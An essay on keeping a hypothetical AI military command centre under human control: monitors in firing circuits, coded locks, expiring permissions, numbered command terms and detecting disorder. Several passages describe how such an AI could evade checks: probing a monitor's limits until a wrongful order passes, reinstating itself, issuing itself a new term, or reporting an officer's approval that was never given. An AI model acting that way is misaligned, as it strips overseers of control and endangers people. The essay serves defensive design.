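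Engineers already knew that the cords running from the cockpit to pull out the pins were part of the problem. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about them in 1959. A programme to remove them was under way in January 1961 but had not reached these two bombs.

### Coded locks

Strong and weak links do little against someone who knows how to use the weapon. By 1961 American nuclear weapons were spreading to bases abroad, and allied soldiers were about to train on them. That October a Sandia report recommended that nobody ever be alone with a weapon and that weapons have coded controls. The National Security Archive (2022) published the report with a history of these controls, now called permissive action links. Each is a lock built into a weapon that prevents a nuclear explosion until the weapon receives a code from a higher authority. In 1962 President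 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The same history describes a problem close to this scenario, involving the Pershing II missile in the 1980s. In launch exercises, a computer ran the real countdown and stopped one second before take-off. William Stevens, a Sandia safety expert, objected that this made a deliberate unauthorised launch possible. An Army captain's solution was to put a device in the missile's first stage that needed its own coded signal. After that, the launch computer could not start the rocket simply by continuing the countdown.

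| Barrier | Accidental detonation | Unauthorised launch | Mistaken but authorised launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links | Main protection | Little help | No help |
| Coded lock | Some help | Main protection | No help, because the code comes with the order |
| Two people who must agree | Some help | Stops one person acting alone | Little help if both see the same false warning |
| Independent evidence of an attack | No help | Little help | Main protection |

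The coded lock in the second row protects against a disordered centre only if the centre does not have the codes. If people keep them on paper in a safe, the centre can order a launch but cannot unlock the weapon. If the centre stores the codes so that it can release them quickly, it can unlock the weapon itself.

### A monitor between the AI and the launcher

Run-time assurance is a way of using a complex computer that nobody can fully verify. The complex controller proposes an action, and a much simpler program, the monitor, checks it against fixed limits. If the proposal breaks a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version called the Simplex architecture. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which normally flies with sophisticated new control software but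 also carries a second controller based on the well-tried rules of the older 747.

The F-16 fighter has used a similar arrangement since 2014 to avoid hitting the ground, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. A computer compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is seconds away and the pilot has not reacted, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

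The F-16's monitor checks only whether the backup could still rescue the aircraft a moment later, not whether the pilot is flying well. It can wait to intervene until a rescue is about to become impossible. Most missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so a launcher's monitor must require evidence before the missile leaves.

Suppose the disordered centre proposes that a coastal battery fire at a ship eight kilometres away, which it calls a hostile warship. The ship is a ferry. In this invented design, the monitor sits in the launcher's firing circuit and runs these checks:

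| Limit | Where the monitor gets its evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is inside the permitted area | The battery's own radar | Pass |
| The ship is where the order places it | The battery's own radar | Pass |
| The ship is not broadcasting as a civilian vessel | The battery's own radio receiver | Fail |
| An officer approved this target in the last five minutes | A key switch wired to the launcher | Fail |
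| No more than two launches in ten minutes | A counter in the monitor | Pass |

If an order fails even one check, the firing circuit stays open. The backup controller keeps the launcher locked, keeps tracking the ship and shows the officer which limits the order broke. The monitor does not need to diagnose the fault in the central system, and it is small enough for engineers to verify.

Verification can show that the monitor enforces its limits, but not that the limits are complete. An order to fire on a fishing boat with no transmitter would pass the third check, and only the officer's key would protect the boat. An enemy warship could broadcast as a ferry and be safe from the battery. A disordered AI might also find the gaps by accident if it sends enough orders. If the limits catch 99 per cent of wrongful orders and the centre sends one a second, the first will get through after about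 100 seconds on average. If the monitor instead refuses all further orders after three rejections until a person resets it, the chance that a wrongful order gets through before then is about 3 per cent.

The monitor is also only as independent as its evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a system's internal record is the same whether or not the system has gone wrong, a monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict in both cases. It will therefore be wrong in one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. For example, an empty list of friendly ships looks the same in the centre's memory whether a fault has wiped it or the whole fleet has gone home. A monitor that reads only this list cannot distinguish these cases, but a radio call to the fleet can.

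Li and colleagues also calculate how many steps an AI can safely take between checks. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and the whole run of steps must be correct with probability *τ*, the longest allowable run is

*L* = ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, *L* is 13. If the navy wants to be 99 per cent sure, and so sets *τ* at 0.99, *L* falls to zero and the same AI may not take a single step that matters without a check. The paper advises checking before any irreversible action, whatever the value of *L*.

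Sometimes there is no safe backup action, as when a ship is under missile attack. The navy must then choose which error to risk, and it is better to choose in peacetime than to leave the choice to the monitor's programmer. But when the order is to attack a distant port, locking the launcher is almost always safe enough, so run-time assurance suits the most destructive weapons best.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

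Requiring a human to approve each launch is also a barrier, and it can fail like any other. Li and colleagues write that whoever approves a launch needs evidence, time and the power to act. They call human judgement ineliminable in their title, but their proof shows only that the check needs information from outside the record, which a radar could supply. They argue separately that people are needed because someone must have the authority to set the goal and answer for it.

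The evidence has to reach the person by a route separate from the AI. American warning of a nuclear attack comes from infrared satellites and from radar, which rely on different physics. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* describes it as unrealistic that an intruder could falsify both in a coordinated way. The chapter treats the systems that carry the warning to the president as the greater concern, because a fault in them could corrupt accurate information. An AI that combined the two streams into a single assessment would be one of those systems, and the president could not tell whether the two sources had agreed.

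More evidence does not help someone who weighs it badly. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) points out that people may trust an AI's results too little as well as too much. An officer who trusted the centre too little would reject its correct warnings along with its false ones.

The time promised for a human decision can easily be lost. If requests for permission arrive from all twenty coastal batteries within the same minute, a single officer has three seconds for each. Peter Singer, a strategist at the research institute New America, puts the traditional time for deciding on a response to a nuclear attack at 15 to 30 minutes. In Singer (2026), *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, he warns that hypersonic gliders may cut this to less than ten minutes, because they can manoeuvre around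 sensors and so escape detection for longer. The loss may be smaller, since infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider. The gliders mainly reduce the time for radar to confirm the warning, and a careful leader would wait for that independent evidence.

The power to refuse is the hardest requirement for a military to accept. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Its objection is understandable, because a crew that judges every order for itself might not carry out a real one. But a person must be able to refuse an order to act as a barrier. The 1980 alerts went no further partly because the next steps needed decisions from people who could say no.

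At the coastal batteries, an officer's inaction should also count as refusal. The officer's key should close a physical switch in the launcher's circuit. If approval travelled as a message through the centre, the disordered AI could report an approval that nobody had given.

### Always and never

Each of these barriers can also stop a launch that a government wants. This is Sagan's conflict between "always" and "never". A 1959 Sandia study acknowledged that nobody can fully have both. It called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" because the military needed its weapons ready.

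Safety and reliability conflict less over accidents than over orders. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links as improving safety without compromising reliability, and arithmetic largely supports this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three safety devices wrongly stays shut once in 1,000 real uses and wrongly opens once in 1,000 accidents. If the devices fail independently, the chance that an accident gets past all three is one in a billion, while about 0.3 per cent of the weapons fail when a government wants them to work, a loss that would affect few war plans.

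An enemy can disable weapons that require codes by attacking the people who hold the codes. If the only codes are in the capital, a strike there disables every weapon. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command disliked this risk so much that it set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. The US Navy also resisted physical locks. For ships, it long insisted on a removable part kept by the local commander, but it considered this unacceptable for submarine missiles because it would have slowed their launch.

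A government can avoid the problem by giving the codes to more people, but any of those people might misuse the codes. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, opposed giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, partly because of the risk of accidents. He mentioned the crash in North Carolina, in which he said an explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance".

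Institutions under pressure to be ready have also been slow to fix known faults. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. According to Stevens's history, the response was mostly delay. A short-range bomber missile with a disputed safety record stayed on alert aircraft until 1990, when the Secretary of Defense banned loading it in peacetime after Congress and the *Washington Post* had taken up the matter.

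### What nuclear states have promised

Nuclear-armed governments have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear use:

| Date | Promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, Britain and the United States will keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The text does not mention AI |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch | Not binding |
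| Fiscal year 2025 | A US defence law, in section 1638, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Covers only the United States |

None of these covers Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. There appears to be no binding international agreement on the subject as of October 2026. Shanahan reports that the United States drafted similar wording for its political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

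The word "informing" in the 2022 text matters because it appears to require human control over the information leaders receive before they decide, as well as over the launch itself. A rule that covers only authorising and carrying out a launch allows an AI to write the warning that persuades a president to attack, provided that the president gives the order. None of the promises comes with inspections, and an outsider could hardly verify how much of a leader's briefing came from a machine. Hruby and Miller called for national declarations of this kind in 2021, but they also wanted research on fail-safe methods, and they judged automated retaliation so risky that states should avoid it altogether.

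### Would a leader hand over the decision?

Singer thinks governments will keep such promises because they never wanted to do otherwise. An AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist an enemy's attempts to feed it false data, which has proved very difficult, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides to train it on. But his main argument is that political leaders who would not let an AI choose a judge will not let it choose nuclear war, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch.

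Militaries also have little use for the technology here, in his view. AI helps them find and hit moving targets thousands of times over, while nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, in which none concerned nuclear decisions. (A secret programme might not appear in published requests.)

This argument is strong for a leader who is alive and considering a first strike. It is weaker for retaliation, because an arrangement that takes effect only after the leaders are dead takes no power from them while they live. A reader commenting on Singer's article points out that the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent for automating part of retaliation. The same reader doubts that a leader in a crisis would refuse to consult the best-informed adviser available, even if it were an AI. Singer anticipates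 this objection by arguing that leaders do not follow advice against their own judgement, but a false warning can change that judgement.

Singer's argument also applies only to nuclear weapons. The political risk that deters a president from automating a nuclear launch is much lower for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, and many navies already let such guns fire by themselves. Standing authority for a coastal battery could begin with incoming missiles, then extend to fast boats, and then to any ship not on a list. Each step would be a separate, fairly technical decision that none of the promises in the table would cover.

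## Isolating a disordered centre and restoring command

A monitor in the firing circuit can keep a launcher locked, but a disordered centre goes on issuing orders until something cuts it off. The navy has to notice the disorder, withdraw the centre's authority, run the batteries without it, put a replacement in charge and reconnect the network.

### Detecting the disorder

A heartbeat is a short message that a computer sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The receiver restarts a timer at each heartbeat and treats the sender as failed if the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout. If the coastal centre sends a heartbeat every five seconds and the timeout is 20 seconds, the batteries will detect a crash within 20 seconds.

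Peripheral systems that use a timeout to detect a crash will sometimes detect one that has not happened. Kleppmann (2016), in an essay on how computers share locks, describes a timeout as only a guess that something is wrong, because a slow network or a faulty clock can also trigger one. He cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive. A 20-second timeout would have treated a healthy machine as crashed.

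Agents can better judge whether a silent agent has failed if they ask others to check. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a network of AI agents that regularly check one another. An agent that gets no answer asks several others to try the silent one, and declares it dead only if they get no answer either. By the paper's formula, detecting a crash takes about 1.58 checking intervals on average, or about 16 seconds if the agents check every ten seconds.

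None of this detects a centre that sends its heartbeat on time but issues senseless orders. The heartbeat often comes from a small separate program, which keeps running whatever state the AI is in. Even an AI that writes the heartbeat itself can report on time that all is well and then order a battery to sink a ferry.

A better test is to mix problems with known answers into the centre's real traffic. One might be an old radar recording of a ferry, for which the right answer is "hold". This exposes a constant defect quickly and an intermittent one slowly. If the centre gets one test in ten wrong, ten tests have only a 65 per cent chance of exposing the defect, and it takes 44 tests to reach 99 per cent. The tests also cover only what the testers thought of, so a centre whose fault affects its ship list might pass every test about aircraft.

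### Who may declare the centre unfit

The centre should not decide whether it is fit to command. In PANDA, an agent that learns of its removal announces itself again, which cancels the removal. This is sensible for a healthy agent with a slow connection, but a disordered centre could use it to reinstate itself every time.

Letting any single battery remove the centre is risky too. Suppose each of the twenty batteries wrongly calls for the centre's removal once every two years. If one call is enough, the navy loses a healthy centre ten times a year. If three batteries must call within the same minute, independent errors will practically never remove it. However, a storm that disturbs all the radars could still trigger three calls at once, and a disorder that affects only one battery's messages would leave the centre in command. An officer outside the network should therefore also be able to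 suspend the centre.

The rule for how much proof an act needs also applies to suspending the centre. Suppose suspending a healthy centre in calm times does 1 unit of harm and leaving a disordered one in command does 100. Suspension is then the better choice once the probability of disorder exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. During a raid, suspending a healthy centre might do 50 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to about 33 per cent.

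The navy can reduce the harm from wrongly removing the centre by doing it in two steps. The first, suspension, would take away the centre's authority to order attacks on ships but leave its information on the batteries' screens, marked as unverified. An officer could reverse a suspension in a minute, so the navy could order one on weak evidence, but it would need stronger evidence for the second step, replacing the centre. An enemy might still try to provoke a suspension just before a raid, but the batteries could keep shooting at incoming missiles, as they could under jamming.

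The power also has to be in the written procedures. The American officers of June 1980 had no such item on their checklist.

### Permissions that expire

An order to stop obeying the centre has to reach every battery, and some may be out of contact. A lease needs no such order because it expires on its own. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights for a limited period. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. While its lease lasts, a computer can use its copy without checking with the file server. If the computer becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire before changing the file.

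Applied to the coastal network (with invented numbers), each battery's authority to fire at ships would last 60 seconds and then lapse unless renewed. Suppose that the clocks in the network differ by at most one second:

1. A battery receives a renewal at 12:00:00, valid until 12:01:00.
2. An officer suspends the centre, and no more renewals arrive.
3. The battery's clock is one second slow, so it shows 12:01:00 when the correct time is 12:01:01.

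The battery may therefore act for about 61 seconds after the last renewal. Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder with a slow clock may go on using a lease that has ended, whereas a fast clock only makes the holder stop early. Their formula for the usable term subtracts the message delay and an allowance for clock error. A battery that did the same would stop after 59 seconds by its own clock and never exceed the minute.

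Software alone cannot enforce the limit. Kleppmann explains that a program can check its lease, freeze, and resume without noticing that the lease has expired. Moving the check closer to the action does not help, because the program can still freeze between the two. A battery computer might check its permission at second 58, hang for half a minute and then fire. The timer should therefore be in the firing circuit and cut the power itself. Even then, it can only prevent new launches, and a missile that leaves at second 60 is still in flight at second 90.

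A shorter permission limits the damage but lapses more often by accident. Suppose the network sends a renewal every ten seconds and loses one in ten at random. After each successful renewal there are five more before the minute is up, and the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. With more than three million renewals a year, each battery would lose its authority about 28 times a year for no good reason. A two-minute permission would almost never lapse this way, but a battery could then obey a disordered centre for twice as long. (Jamming does not lose messages at random, and a long jam defeats either term.)

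The more serious weakness is that a disordered centre can keep renewing permissions. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but excludes certain Byzantine failures, and it does not cover a centre that signs a fresh permission every ten seconds while misidentifying ferries. An independent party must issue each renewal, or at least sign it.

An officer who had to renew the permissions by hand every minute would press the button 1,440 times a day and soon stop thinking about it. A small separate computer could do the routine work. It would renew the permissions only while the centre passed its tests and the launchers' monitors were not rejecting an unusual number of orders. An officer would have to renew the small computer's authority every four hours. If the small computer broke down, the permissions would lapse.

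### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Letting a system's permissions lapse is safe only if it is safe for the system to stop. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights, which tested whether it was safe for Waymo's driverless taxis to stop.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog slowed replies, which in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

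Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that some signals were dark from noon, without notable trouble for the cars. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that not all the stops were related to dark signals.

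The city's account is harsher. After a hearing in March 2026, its transport authority, SFCTA, reported that over 1,500 taxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That must be a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there. SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the power cut. The human fallback was also overloaded. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

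A small excess of requests can cause this kind of overload. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After 55 minutes, 1,100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait another 11 minutes, although capacity is only a sixth below demand. According to Reid and colleagues, one way systems of AI agents may fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

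Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". The cars did what their designers intended, and the delay of nearly an hour between the surge and the decision to suspend the service supports his view.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't have to send a request. The alarm would suit a navy well, but the fleet-wide message would not, because it removes a human check when the people doing the checking are overloaded. That is reasonable for a car, which can fall back on an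 ordinary traffic rule, but a battery that stopped asking its officers whenever they were busy would be most dangerous in a crisis.

A stopped car does harm because it blocks other people. A missile in a locked launcher blocks nobody, so halting an attack on a distant port before launch does little harm. Stopping an air-defence unit under attack is at least as harmful as stopping a car, because people depend on the unit to act within seconds. Stopping after launch is also different from never launching. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over, which gave them somewhere to stop, but some missiles need guidance until they hit, and ending the guidance does not bring them back. The mixed rule for lost contact suits this case too. Authority to attack ships would lapse after a minute, but a battery could still defend itself and finish guiding any missile it had launched under a valid order.

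### Two centres at once

Engineers call a system split-brain when two of its computers both act as the one in charge. Suppose a cable breaks and the standby centre stops receiving heartbeats, the regular signals that show the main centre is running. The standby centre takes over and clears a friendly frigate to enter the harbour. The old centre is still running and in contact with eight southern batteries, but it has no record of the frigate, so it orders those batteries to fire on it.

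Kleppmann's remedy is a number that rises each time control is transferred. In his example, one program takes a lock with number 33 and then freezes. Its lock expires, and a second program takes over with number 34. When the first program resumes and tries to write to the shared file, the storage computer rejects the request because it has already accepted a request numbered 34. The storage computer must do the checking because the first program resumes as if it still held the lock.

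The navy can number its centres' terms of command in the same way. Suppose the old centre held term 7 and the new one holds term 8. Every order carries its term number, and a battery that has accepted term 8 rejects any order from term 7, even if its signature is valid. The launcher should make this check itself.

A battery that has not received notice of term 8 will still obey orders from term 7. The navy therefore needs the expiring permission, which runs out after 61 seconds if the independent party stops renewing term 7. The new centre should issue no conflicting orders until that permission expires. Gray and Cheriton's file server takes the same precaution after a crash by waiting for the longest lease it had granted to expire.

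The centre must not issue the numbers either, because a disordered centre could declare itself term 9. Kleppmann notes that a counter on one machine is lost if the machine fails, while counters on several machines drift out of sync, so computers need a formal procedure for agreeing on the next number. A navy changes centres so rarely that two officers with a signing key could issue each new number by hand.

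### What PANDA can replace

PANDA uses a version of numbered terms. When its agents work in a chain and one appears to fail, the agent before it gives the work to a substitute under a higher "generation" number. Agents further along drop any message with a lower number, so the old chain stops if the original agent turns out to be still running.

The agents can also work in a star around an orchestrator, which is closer to the coastal network. If a worker fails, the orchestrator gives its task to another agent with the same abilities. If the orchestrator fails, another agent starts a new one from its saved copy of the plan and the finished work.

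Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages, with ten worker agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In one test, at least one agent crashed during every question. PANDA produced an answer every time, while three rival systems never did, though wrong answers also counted. With full access to Wikipedia, the star version scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit, close to the 74 it scored in a separate test without crashes.

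In another test, one agent always returned an unrelated search result. The star version answered 64 per cent of questions exactly right, compared with 66.5 per cent without the fault. This is good evidence that PANDA can replace workers that have crashed or are plainly off topic, but it is not evidence about a disordered centre. Laws and Nita-Rotaru report no separate test in which the orchestrator crashed, and no test in which it issued plausible but wrong instructions. They also checked a mathematical model of the protocols, which showed, for example, that every completed task had an agent assigned for each ability it needed, though a very bad plan could also meet that condition.

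PANDA has an option that gives the same task to several agents, accepts the first successful response and cancels the rest. This copes well with crashes, but it would be dangerous in a weapon because PANDA would accept the quickest agent's answer without a vote, even if it was wrong.

### Reconnecting the batteries

A replacement that starts from the old centre's saved state may inherit the disorder. If the saved state includes the empty list of friendly ships, the new centre will send the empty list too. An earlier saved state would be safer, but operators may not know when the disorder began. The new centre should rebuild its picture from the radars, the harbour's register and direct calls to ships, and use the old saved state only to look for discrepancies.

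Orders that piled up during the interruption are another hazard. Suppose the old centre ordered a battery at 14:01 to fire at a position eight kilometres out, and the message arrives at 14:25, when a ferry is passing through that position. The battery can reject this order, and all others from term 7, by term number. Orders from term 8 can also be delayed, so each should carry an expiry time, and the battery should discard any that arrive late. The new centre can issue a fresh order if the target is still there. The battery can keep old instructions not to fire at a ship until an officer reviews them, because a mistaken one does less harm than a mistaken order to fire.

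One reason to reconnect slowly is to avoid overloading the system. When Facebook's engineers restored their network in October 2021, they did not switch every service on at once, because the surge in traffic could have caused new crashes and the data centres' power use, which had fallen by tens of megawatts, would have jumped back suddenly. Waymo also brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

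The other reason is that the repair may not have worked. At first, the new centre could receive live data and propose orders that no battery obeys, while officers compare its proposals with their own judgement. If it gets 300 decisions right in a row, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. That is a poor standard for a weapon, so the navy might next reconnect only one battery and still require an officer's key for each launch. It could then reconnect four, and then the rest. If the ship list is still empty, only one battery will receive it on the first day.

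### Practising the loss of the centre

Engineers test such arrangements by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching what happens. The tests of PANDA used this method, as did Chen and colleagues when they planted errors in chains of AI agents. They generated their faults from recorded starting numbers, so engineers can repeat exactly the same fault after a repair and see whether the result has changed.

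For the coastal network, a useful programme would include faults that leave the heartbeat intact:

| Planted fault | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| The centre stops | Every battery loses its authority to attack ships within 61 seconds |
| The centre sends punctual heartbeats and an empty ship list | The independent computer stops renewing, and no launcher unlocks |
| The old centre returns and issues orders under term 7 | Every battery that has accepted term 8 rejects them |
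| All twenty links fail together | Officers can still reach one another by another route |

The crews must disconnect the launchers first. They must also keep test data away from the live system, because simulated attack data caused the American false alarm of November 1979.

Rehearsals can help engineers recover from an outage but miss problems that appear only in a larger failure. Facebook regularly held "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills taught its engineers to bring services back without overloading them, which helped in the 2021 outage. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, so no drill had revealed what would happen when every DNS server withdrew at once. Similarly, smaller outages had given Waymo confidence in a procedure that broke down in a large one.

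Real operations reveal faults that nobody thought to plant, provided people report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA was a good choice because it does not license or punish pilots.

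An operator left to decide what to disclose may publish less. Waymo at first claimed its count of stops was confidential, then released it voluntarily after the regulator asked. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the March hearing would not disclose how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

In the coastal network, each launcher's monitor can automatically log every wrongful order it blocks as a near miss. The navy can use this log to estimate how often wrongful launches will happen before the first one occurs. If the monitors block 99 out of 100 wrongful orders and the log shows 20 blocked orders in a year, the navy should expect a wrongful launch about once in five years.
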